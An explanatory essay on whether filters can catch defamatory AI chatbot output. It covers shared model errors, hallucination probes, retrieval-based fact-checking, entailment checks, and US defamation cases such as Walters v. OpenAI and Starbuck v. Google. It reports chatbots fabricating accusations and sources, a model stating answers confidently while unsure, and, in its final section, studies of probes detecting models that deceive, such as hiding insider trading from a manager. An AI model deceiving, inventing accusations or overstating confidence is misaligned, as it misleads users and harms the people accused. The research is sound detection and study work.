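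Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Buying the classifier from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent check.

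The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked correct answers wrong when it hadn't learned them. A filter is often much smaller than the chatbot it checks, to save time and money, so it could pass falsehoods that both models learned and block true accusations that only the chatbot learned.

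A filter can miss many more false accusations if it shares the chatbot's factual errors. Suppose it shares the chatbot's mistake in 40% of cases and always passes those, and passes 20% of the rest. It then passes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%, of false accusations, compared with 20% if its errors were independent of the chatbot's.

How often two models share the same false accusation probably depends on where it comes from. If thousands of web pages repeat a false rumour about an actor, both models have probably learned it, but if a chatbot invents a conviction for Dana Reed, a second model has no particular reason to invent the same one. Two models can more easily agree by accident on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few wrong answers.

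A company could make the check more independent by asking the second model an open question about the treasurer of the Hillside food bank, without mentioning embezzlement. If the answer also includes a conviction in 2021, both models probably learned it from somewhere, though the source could be wrong. Asking "Is it true that Reed was convicted?" is a weaker test, because the model may answer yes just because the accusation is plausible.

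### Flagging invented names as they appear

A probe can also run inside the chatbot while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places and citations token by token. The probes add almost no delay and give the filter information that isn't in the text. The chatbot's activations may differ between a sentence it recalled from training and an equally fluent one it made up.

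The training data came from models' long answers to questions about history, science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

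A simple linear probe detected invented details in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B with a ROC-AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. The better probe caught 72% of the invented details at a false positive rate of 10%. If 3% of a chatbot's accusations were false and the probe had the same error rates on them, about 18% of the accusations it flagged would be false.

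Probes worked well on text from models they weren't trained on, with a ROC-AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the original model's own text. A company can therefore run the probe in a separate filter model, though that model has to process the whole answer itself. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that this text contains correct facts that a smaller model hasn't stored, which would be the same problem that Kim and colleagues found with weak graders.

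Probes transferred less well between short and long answers. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. The loss in the other direction was less than 0.05. A chatbot's accusations often appear in the middle of a long biography, so a developer who trains on trivia because it is much cheaper to label may get a probe that judges those accusations less accurately.

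The probes' main weakness for defamation is that they detect invented things, while many factual errors are false relations between real things. Dana Reed, the food bank and the crime of embezzlement all exist, and the sentence is false only because it connects them. The probes do catch some relational errors, because the labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't trace the error to a single name. The researchers still list these errors as the central limit of their method. It should work better on accusations with invented details, such as a lawsuit with a made-up case number.

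Obeso and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, the model's remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't ready for products.

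### An unsure model and a false claim

Most of these methods measure something close to uncertainty, which doesn't show whether a claim is false. A model may be sure of a false claim if it has learned a popular rumour about an actor, and unsure of a true one if its training data included only one short news story about Reed's conviction. Low confidence is still a reason to check a claim.

Researchers' labels can hide this difference. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the search found too little information to judge it, which is reasonable for a system that warns readers about unsupported details. But if Reed's conviction appears only in a paper file at the courthouse, this method would label it "hallucinated" even though it is true. A probe trained on many such labels would learn to flag true but poorly documented claims.

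How confident a chatbot sounds is separate from both how sure it is and whether it is right. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. A filter that looks for hedges like "possibly" or "I believe" would miss those cases, while a probe might catch them. Even then, the probe would only have detected a guess, which may be right. It would not show that the model is lying, and detecting lies is a separate research problem.

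Training can change how often a model guesses without making it more reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether models adjust how often they answer when told the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That is 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring stated in the prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough.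 With L at 3 and at 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

All four models scored better at every penalty when they answered each question twice, compared the two answers and declined if the answers disagreed. The same check would suit accusations, since a chatbot that invents a crime for Reed may well invent a different one the next time. It wouldn't catch a rumour that the model has learned well enough to repeat in both answers.

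A filter that uses stored knowledge therefore needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false", for claims it has no reliable information about. A company could pass claims the filter recognises as true, block those that contradict something well documented, and send the rest to a slower check. Most accusations against people like Dana Reed would go to the slower check.

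## What looking up evidence adds and what it leaves undecided

A slower check can search for documents about Dana Reed that were not in any model's training data. The check takes several steps before it compares the accusation with a document, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the verdict.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the chatbot writes, "Dana Reed has been treasurer of the Hillside food bank since 2018. She was convicted of embezzlement in 2021." A system that looks up evidence would have to:

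1. Extract the claim. The second sentence doesn't name anyone, so the system rewrites it as a claim about "Dana Reed, treasurer of the Hillside food bank".
2. Identify the person, by collecting details that separate this Dana Reed from others, such as a job, a town or an age.
3. Search for the conviction, and also for an acquittal or an appeal.
4. Select a few useful passages from what may be hundreds of pages.
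5. Compare each passage with the claim.
6. Decide whether the claim is true, false or unresolved, and what to do with the answer.

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built for claims that journalists had checked. The system searched Google for the claim's main words and for questions that a language model wrote about the claim. It then ranked the sentences it found, kept three, and labelled each as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. A fixed rule turned these labels into a verdict: "supported" or "refuted" if all the relevant sentences had the same label, "conflicting evidence" if their labels differed, and "not enough evidence" if no sentence was relevant.

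That rule is too crude for criminal accusations. If one article reports Reed's conviction and a later one reports that an appeal court quashed it, the rule returns "conflicting evidence", even though the later article shows that the conviction no longer stands. A defamation filter would need to account for the date of each document and how much its author could have known.

### Searching only for accusations

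Looking up evidence for every answer would be slow. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes a fact-checking contest that allowed each system up to a minute per claim. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints results from the contest, in which the entries took between 7 and 54 seconds.

A company can avoid most of the delay with two stages, so that the search stage checks only the accusations that a fast text filter has flagged. If the text filter takes t seconds, the search stage takes T seconds, and the filter sends on a share s of the answers, then

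average delay = t + sT.

With t = 0.02, T = 30 and s = 1%, the average delay is 0.32 seconds, compared with 30 seconds if the company searched for every answer. But one user in a hundred waits half a minute. The chatbot could show that user the rest of the answer first and hold back the accusation.

The savings in money are similar. Suppose a search costs two cents and the chatbot produces 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 contain an accusation. Checking every answer would cost $2,000, and checking only the accusations would cost $20. But a real text filter makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of the accusations and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers, it flags 900 + 1,980 = 2,880 answers, which cost about $58 to check. That is still cheap, even though about two-thirds of the searches are unnecessary.

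The accusations that the text filter misses are a bigger problem, because nothing later in the system will catch them. If the filter passes on 90% of false accusations and the search stage recognises 80% of those, the whole system catches only 72%. A developer should therefore set the filter's threshold low, since an unnecessary search costs two cents and a missed accusation could ruin someone's reputation.

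### Early results and later progress

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their system on claims drawn from 4,568 that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Human annotators had gathered evidence for each claim, using documents published before the claim wherever possible. The system's macro F1 was 0.17 with no evidence, 0.23 with evidence it found itself, and 0.49 with the annotators' evidence. The evidence it found itself therefore improved its score by less than a fifth as much as the annotators' evidence did.

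The researchers inspected 20 claims to see why. Google's results contained useful evidence for 9 of them, and for 16 when the researchers searched with the annotators' questions, so much of the difficulty was in knowing what to ask. For Reed, "Dana Reed embezzlement" is an obvious search, but the name of the county court might be more useful.

ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 without search, scored 0.39 in the same test, well above the system that searched. But it often made up its evidence. It correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. A filter that did this with accusations could mislead any human reviewer who relied on its explanation.

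Later systems used search much better. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on 500 of these claims. GPT-4o alone chose the right verdict 53.2% of the time, while InFact, a system that combines GPT-4o with retrieved evidence, did so 72.4% of the time. Always answering "refuted" would score 61%, because journalists mostly investigate claims they suspect are false. GPT-4o alone did worse than that baseline, while InFact beat it by about 11 points.

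The 2025 contest was stricter, because a correct verdict counted only if the system's evidence was close enough to the annotators' evidence. The winner scored 0.33. Some systems may have lost points for citing good evidence that the annotators hadn't used. All of them also had to run on a computer the organisers supplied, which ruled out the largest models. Still, the low score suggests systems often reach a correct verdict without finding the evidence a person would want to see.

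### Recall, web search and curated summaries

The largest comparison of recall and search is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information.

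The researchers drew 12,306 claims for the standard models and used half of them for the more expensive models that reason at length or search the web. After removing claims that caused technical errors, they had 6,137 on which they could compare every model.

Each model first saw only the claim and who had made it. Some could also use their provider's built-in web search. In another condition, the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen from a database of 24,451 for their similarity to the claim. The table shows the share of claims each model rated exactly right. The results with summaries are for models given six.

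| Model | Recall alone | Web search | Curated summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| o1 | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not tested | 41% | not tested |

Rating every claim "False" would have been right about 31% of the time, so without looking up evidence, most of these models did no better than a system that ignored the claim. The six-point scale is partly responsible, because a model that rates a "Mostly false" claim "False" gets no credit. A defamation filter could work with fewer categories. The models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones store more facts.

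Web search greatly helped the GPT models but slightly hurt the Gemini models, which almost never included a link in their answers. Whether a filter has web search is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform, so developers need to test the particular combination of model and search engine.

GPT-4o did well with search because it often found PolitiFact's own article about the claim, which it linked to in 46% of its answers. The curated summaries made the task even easier, because each one ended with PolitiFact's rating, and the right summary was among the six provided 98% of the time. A model could do very well by finding the matching summary and copying the rating.

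DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by their access to information, not by their reasoning about it. The experiment is good evidence that models can use a published verdict, but weaker evidence that they could reach one themselves from court papers and news stories. A filter would have to do that for Reed, because no fact-checker has written about her.

The study also suggests that models may handle cases like hers badly. When the matching summary was missing, a model should usually have answered that it lacked information, but the models were poor at recognising these cases and tended to give a rating anyway. Such cases made up only about 3% of the test, so they barely affected the overall scores, but they might be the majority for a filter that checks accusations against private people.

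### Evidence without the verdict

Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, came closer to testing whether models can reason from evidence. They built PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles, and removed sentences that stated the verdict. They prepared the evidence in three ways. In the first, they copied the sentences in which the journalist had linked to a source. In the second, a language model rewrote those sentences so that they made sense alone, for example by replacing "He" with "Volodymyr Zelenskyy". In the third, a language model read the whole article and wrote out the most important evidence.

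The best results came mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. With two ratings, true and false, its macro F1 was 0.68 with the copied sentences, 0.74 with the rewritten ones and 0.81 with the evidence a model had chosen. With five ratings, the scores were 0.28, 0.35 and 0.42. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.39 with two ratings and 0.10 with five.

In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, a similar model, Llama 3.2 90B, scored 0.84 on six ratings when it had summaries that included the verdict. The tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from 0.84 to 0.42 suggests that much of the higher score came from having the verdicts.

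Even 0.81 is probably optimistic for a defamation filter. A journalist had already investigated each claim and collected the evidence, so the models didn't have to find it. Sahitaj and colleagues didn't test the same models without evidence, so it's hard to know how much the models remembered about these well-known claims.

Rewriting also made evidence easier to find. When the researchers searched the whole collection using the claim as the query, the top ten results included 21% of the relevant copied sentences and 36% of those Llama had rewritten. A sentence like "She pleaded guilty in March" shares no words with a search for Dana Reed until rewriting adds her name.

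Adding the name also creates a risk for defamation. If "she" refers to a different defendant in the same article, the rewriting model has created false evidence that Reed pleaded guilty. Two annotators checked 200 extracted statements from PrimeFacts and found no factual errors. That is encouraging, but a careful filter would keep the original passage and check it before approving an accusation.

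### Evidence that nobody has written

A search can refute an accusation directly only if someone has published something that contradicts it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published a document saying that the sharks were safe, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the mistaken belief that the vaccines contained an oil from shark livers.

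One study examined how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that contradicted the claim itself in only 20 cases. In 49, they needed to know where the claim came from to show, for example, that it misread a law or came from a satirical article. They rejected five more because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and one because experts said it was false.

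As with the shark claim, a search is unlikely to find evidence against an invented conviction, because local newspapers don't report that a treasurer has never been convicted. Tracing the source may not help either. A filter can read an article that the chatbot cites, but if the chatbot made up the accusation, there is no source to find.

Tests of automated fact-checking can hide this difficulty by including evidence published after fact-checkers investigated the claim. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a large collection of claims with search results attached. For 69.7% of its 16,244 false claims, they found results that came from a fact-checking article or discussed the verdict. A model they trained on the collection's PolitiFact claims chose the right rating for 59% of the claims with such leaked evidence and 26% of those without.

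Schlichtkrull and colleagues added their date limit to prevent such leaks, and it mostly worked. About 6% of the answers in one part of their data still came from fact-checking sites, often because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. They warned that their data and models weren't meant for automated content moderation.

### Support is different from truth

Many systems compare an answer with a set of documents, which is a more modest task than fact-checking. The documents might be search results, files the user uploaded or the sources the chatbot cites. These systems usually use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

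A filter has to check whether the document implies the chatbot's claim, because one statement can imply another without the reverse being true. "A court convicted Dana Reed of embezzling $4,000" implies that Reed has a criminal conviction, but a criminal conviction doesn't imply embezzlement. Sahitaj and colleagues checked the other direction, whether their rewritten sentences implied the originals, because they wanted to know if the original meaning had survived. Their check would miss a wrong name, since "Dana Reed pleaded guilty" implies that somebody pleaded guilty, whoever the original sentence was about.

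Even a perfect entailment model measures only whether the documents support the claim, and the documents may all be wrong. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false claims for which automatic detection had found no leaked evidence, and they found documents supporting 40 of them. In 35 of those cases, the documents were also misinformation. An entailment model would have correctly labeled the claims as supported.

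The same accusation about Reed can therefore end up in any of four positions:

| | Reed's conviction is real | Reed's conviction is invented |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved document reports it | The filter passes a true accusation | A gossip site has repeated a rumour, and the filter passes a false accusation |
| No retrieved document reports it | The only record is in a courthouse filing cabinet, and the filter flags a true accusation | The filter flags a false accusation |

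Defamation law makes the top-right position more serious. Under the repetition rule, in both American and English law, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation can be liable for it even if they name the person who first made it. Without this rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a damaging lie by adding "people say".

Suppose a blog quotes a former volunteer accusing Reed of theft, and the chatbot writes, "A former volunteer says that Dana Reed stole from the food bank." The blog fully supports this sentence, so a document check passes it. The sentence may still be defamatory if Reed stole nothing. A filter that followed the repetition rule would remove "a former volunteer says" and look for evidence of the theft itself.

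But the filter should keep the attribution when the chatbot accurately reports a court case, because the law often protects such reports. If the chatbot writes that prosecutors have charged Reed with embezzlement, the filter should compare the sentence with the charges without requiring proof of the crime. It therefore has to identify the type of document it has found as well as check the contents. The publisher and format are often enough to identify the type. However, the protection varies between states, and a chatbot's summary may lose that protection by making the charges sound like a conviction.

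### The lawsuit in Google's summary

A support check is most useful when a chatbot cites real documents and misreports them. In a complaint included in its *Summons* (2025), Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, accuses Google of doing this in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In September 2024, employees found a summary stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The company says no such lawsuit existed.

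The summary cited four sources. According to the complaint, they were:

- a Minnesota *Star Tribune* article about homeowners with hidden solar fees, which doesn't mention a state lawsuit against Wolf River;
- a customer review on Angie's List, which doesn't mention one either;
- a 2022 announcement by the Attorney General, which lists ten parties connected with a solar lawsuit, none of them Wolf River;
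- a KROC News article about the same lawsuit, which names other companies and never mentions Wolf River.

If the complaint describes these four sources accurately, none of them implies that the state sued Wolf River, so an entailment model should have flagged the summary. A cruder check that only matched words might have missed the error, because the sources together contain almost every word of the accusation. Some are about solar companies that the Attorney General did sue, and the review is about Wolf River. Before accepting the accusation, a check has to find a single source, or a valid chain of sources, that connects the company with the lawsuit.

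Asking the question again wouldn't have exposed the error so easily. The complaint quotes several summaries that Google gave for similar searches. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024, but all mentioned a lawsuit. A filter that compared repeated answers might have detected the conflicting dates and still classified the lawsuit as real.

The complaint says that customers cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, because of the summaries. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google had the case moved to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. His ruling is the latest reported development, and it didn't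 address whether the summaries were defamatory.

Others have reported problems like the one in Wolf River's complaint. Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026) mentions a study which found that AI Overviews regularly contain claims that their cited sources don't support. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene alleges in his suit that a summary cited a Wikipedia article for a life sentence the article didn't mention. Companies could catch errors like these without deciding what is true or running another search, because they already have the answer and its sources and can compare them.

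### The wrong Dana Reed

A document about a conviction doesn't show that an accusation is true if the document concerns someone else. Suppose a court in the next county convicted another Dana Reed of embezzlement in 2021. A search for the name and the crime will return that case first, and an entailment model that compares only names will treat it as confirming the accusation.

If the chatbot accused the treasurer because it had confused the two people, the filter's search will probably find the same record that caused the mistake. A filter could require a second matching detail, such as a date of birth, an address or an employer. Many news stories don't include one, so this rule would also leave some true accusations unconfirmed.

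Companies have the same problem. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes a German case in which users searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam". Google's summary described the company as known for dubious business practices. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud, and held Google responsible. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

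### When a search finds nothing

An empty search, like a gap in a model's memory, is strong evidence of falsity only if a true accusation would probably have turned up. Let r be the share of true accusations that the search would confirm, and suppose for simplicity that it never confirms a false one. Then

odds of falsity after finding nothing = odds of falsity before × 1/(1 − r).

Finding nothing multiplies the odds by 20 if r is 95% and leaves them unchanged if r is zero. The table applies the formula to accusations against Reed, with invented values of r and two base rates.

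| Accusation and search | r | Chance it is false if 3% of accusations are false | Chance it is false if 30% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conviction, checked in a nearly complete court index | 95% | 38% | 90% |
| A conviction, checked only on news websites | 30% | 4% | 38% |
| A theft that nobody reported | 0% | 3% | 30% |

The court index is by far the most useful source. It confirms 95% of the true accusations, so the filter can pass those immediately. But if only 3% of accusations are false, a company that blocks every accusation it can't confirm would block about 49 true ones for every 30 false ones.

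The absence of a name is more informative when the source is a complete list. For example, the Attorney General's announcement in the Wolf River case lists the parties to a particular lawsuit. If the list is complete, a company that isn't on it isn't a defendant in that lawsuit. A web search doesn't cover a complete set of records, so a filter that finds nothing may have missed a relevant source.

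Even a good court index may omit sealed convictions. If a court convicted Reed in 2021 and later sealed the file, the index may look the same as if nobody had ever charged her. If an old news story about the conviction is still online, the filter can't tell whether the newspaper made a mistake or the court sealed the record. It might also be wrong to repeat the conviction without explaining that the record was sealed.

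The accusation that Reed "took money from the food bank" is the hardest to check, because even a better search engine couldn't find what is in the charity's private accounts or what a volunteer remembers. The charity could settle the question by sharing its accounts, but it has no reason to share them with a chatbot company.

How the chatbot should handle an unconfirmed accusation depends on the question. If the user asked who runs the food bank, the chatbot can answer fully without mentioning the accusation. If the user asked whether Reed has a criminal record, it can name the court index it searched and report that it found no conviction there. This answer is accurate even if a sealed file exists, and it lets the chatbot avoid accusing anyone.

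## Whether a filter can judge the speaker's state of mind

In an American defamation case, the person suing has to show that the speaker was at fault, even if the accusation is proven false. For example, a newspaper might wrongly report that Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement because its editors relied on a court clerk who misread a file. Even a filter with perfect information about Reed would have no record of what the editors relied on.

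### Why American law protects some false statements

The modern rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed a full-page advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in the South. The advertisement got several facts wrong, including how many times the police had arrested Martin Luther King. L. B. Sullivan, who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a local jury, although the advertisement never named him. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that people inevitably make some mistakes when they argue about public affairs, and that punishing every mistake would also silence true criticism. The Court later decided *Hepps* based on the same concern.

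The Court therefore required public officials to prove actual malice, and later extended the rule to public figures. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than is usual in civil cases.

Recklessness, the weaker form of actual malice, requires much more than carelessness. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a candidate for office in Louisiana read out on television a union member's claim that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff, without checking it. The Supreme Court held that he wasn't reckless, because a reckless speaker must actually have had serious doubts about the truth. The justices admitted that this test might reward people for not asking questions. But a speaker can't win just by claiming to have believed the story. Jurors may infer doubt if the speaker made the story up, relied on an anonymous phone call or repeated something wildly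 improbable.

*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) dealt with publishers who choose not to find out whether a claim is true. An Ohio newspaper printed a witness's accusation that a candidate for judge used "dirty tricks" to get evidence against an opponent's staff. Its journalists never interviewed the witness's sister, who could have confirmed or denied the story, and didn't listen to a tape the candidate had given them. The Court held that failing to investigate doesn't prove actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can.

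Private people have less to prove. In Gertz (1974), the Supreme Court let each state choose its own standard for them, as long as the state required some fault. The justices thought that private people have less chance to answer an accusation in public and haven't invited attention. Most states chose negligence. The treasurer of a small food bank is probably a private person, but she could become a public figure for a particular dispute if she campaigned about it in the press. To apply the right standard, a filter would also have to decide whether the person is a public figure, and lawyers often disagree about that.

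Some politicians and judges want to abandon the Sullivan rule. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *actual malice*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, that the Supreme Court refused in mid-2026 to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in a suit against CNN. The appeal could have given the Court a chance to abandon the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the rule again, but it remains in force.

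### When the user is the speaker

Users often ask a chatbot for text to publish under their own names. If a user posts a chatbot's draft about Reed to a neighbourhood group, Reed could sue the user. The court would examine what the user knew, but the filter has access only to the conversation.

| What the user writes | What it suggests | What the filter can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "I know Dana Reed was never convicted, but write a post that says she was." | The user knows the accusation is false | Whether the user will publish it |
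| "My brother saw Dana Reed take cash from the till. Help me warn people." | The user may believe it | Whether the brother exists, and whether he is reliable |
| "Write a post about Dana Reed's conviction for embezzlement." | Very little | Whether the user has read the court file or made it up |
| "Don't look anything up, just write it." | The user may be avoiding the truth | Whether the user is simply in a hurry |

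Only the first request is easy to judge. A filter that blocked drafts after an open admission like this would rarely be wrong, and it would need no information about Reed. But it would stop only people who confess, since anyone else could leave out the first half of the sentence.

The user's state of mind can also change during the conversation. Suppose the chatbot replies that it searched the county's court index and found no conviction. If the user posts the accusation anyway, Reed's lawyer could use the reply as evidence that the user had reason to doubt the accusation. The filter still can't judge the user's fault when the chatbot replies, because courts look at what a speaker knew at the time of publication, and by then the user may have phoned the court and found the record.

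### When the company is the speaker

Courts have to decide which employees' knowledge counts as a company's state of mind. In Sullivan, the *Times* had news stories in its files that contradicted parts of the advertisement. The Supreme Court held that the files didn't prove actual malice, because the plaintiff had to show what the staff responsible for the advertisement knew, and they hadn't checked the files. Delaware courts follow the same rule. As Adams explains in the Starbuck case, the state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication.

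This rule was designed for newspapers, where somebody reads an article before it is published. Nobody at an AI company normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. When the chatbot first invents a conviction for Reed, the company's employees may never have heard of her. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the employees already knew of the problem, for example from an earlier complaint.

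Fabrication is weaker evidence against an AI company than against a person, because a reporter who makes up a story knows it is made up, while a chatbot can make one up without any human knowing. Adams nevertheless counted in Starbuck's favour the allegation that Google's AI fabricates its sources, since courts have accepted fabrication as a sign of actual malice in other cases. The court may later have to decide whether that inference holds when a machine does the fabricating.

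### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia judge who ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 gave three separate reasons: the journalist, Riehl, could not reasonably have taken the output as fact; Mark Walters had not proved fault; and Walters had suffered no damage that the law would compensate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out these reasons with quotations from the order.

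Walters failed to show fault under either standard. To show negligence, he needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and he offered none. He argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all when it knew ChatGPT made things up. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence.

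The judge also found that Walters was a public figure and therefore had to prove actual malice as well. By his own account, his radio programme attracts 1.2 million users for each 15-minute segment. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce false output and to warn users about it, and Walters did not challenge this testimony.

The warnings that made the output hard to believe were also part of the evidence that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. This second use seems more doubtful, because a general notice that ChatGPT can be wrong is evidence that OpenAI took some trouble over errors, but not of what an employee knew about a particular accusation. A company could display the same notice while ignoring a letter from Reed.

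The decision on damages was the simplest. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he hadn't first asked OpenAI for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required proof of actual malice.

Eric Goldman's blog treats the case as weak and as giving only limited guidance. It also points out that judging care by industry practice is a problem because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that practice. Smaller companies could then look careless for failing to match it.

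Filters could change what counts as reasonable care. A common approach to negligence in American law compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a search costs two cents, 3% of a chatbot's accusations are false, the search catches 80% of those, and each false accusation does $10,000 of harm. The search prevents 0.03 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $240 of expected harm per accusation. On these invented figures, a company that skipped it would look careless. The calculation leaves out delays and the true accusations that the check would block, and the judge in Walters looked for professional standards rather than a calculation. But a future plaintiff could have an expert testify that competent developers check accusations before delivering them, the kind of evidence missing in Walters.

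### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's case includes a history of complaints, which Walters lacked. According to his lawsuit, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that her efforts to help had failed and that she had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, that month.

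Google's legal department then received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after the second letter, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg.

Adams had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them. 

Judge Adams therefore considered the possibility that the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. Google objected that letters to its lawyers don't show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department falls outside the group of responsible people, since managing an AI product is a team effort.

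Starbuck's complaint also relies on his claim that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he must have manipulated the AI into producing this. Adams declined to assume so this early in the case, and allowed that the AI might be able to examine its own design and might have reported it correctly.

The chatbot's confession looks like weak evidence of what people at Google intended. A chatbot produces statements about its own design the same way it produces statements about Dana Reed, and it can invent both. Starbuck himself argues that this AI repeatedly makes things up. Emails between employees, training instructions or records of who handled the complaints would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

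The ruling lets the case proceed but does not establish that Google acted with actual malice. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive", whereas the judge in Walters ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and the letters may turn out to be vague or about other statements.

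A developer could give a filter access to letters like Starbuck's, but matching an answer to an earlier complaint is different from judging what employees believed.

### Could a model's internals stand in for knowledge?

Some researchers try to detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false. Such a method might seem to test directly for actual malice, by examining the model's activations instead of an editor's state of mind.

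In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, partly on examples with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as a model hiding insider trading from its manager. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too unreliable for a strong defence.

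Other lies are harder to detect. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. The lies vary in what they are about and in the model's reason for lying. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds, especially when a reader couldn't have recognised the lie from the conversation alone. This seriously limits their use for defamation, because the conversation rarely shows that a defamatory statement is a lie.

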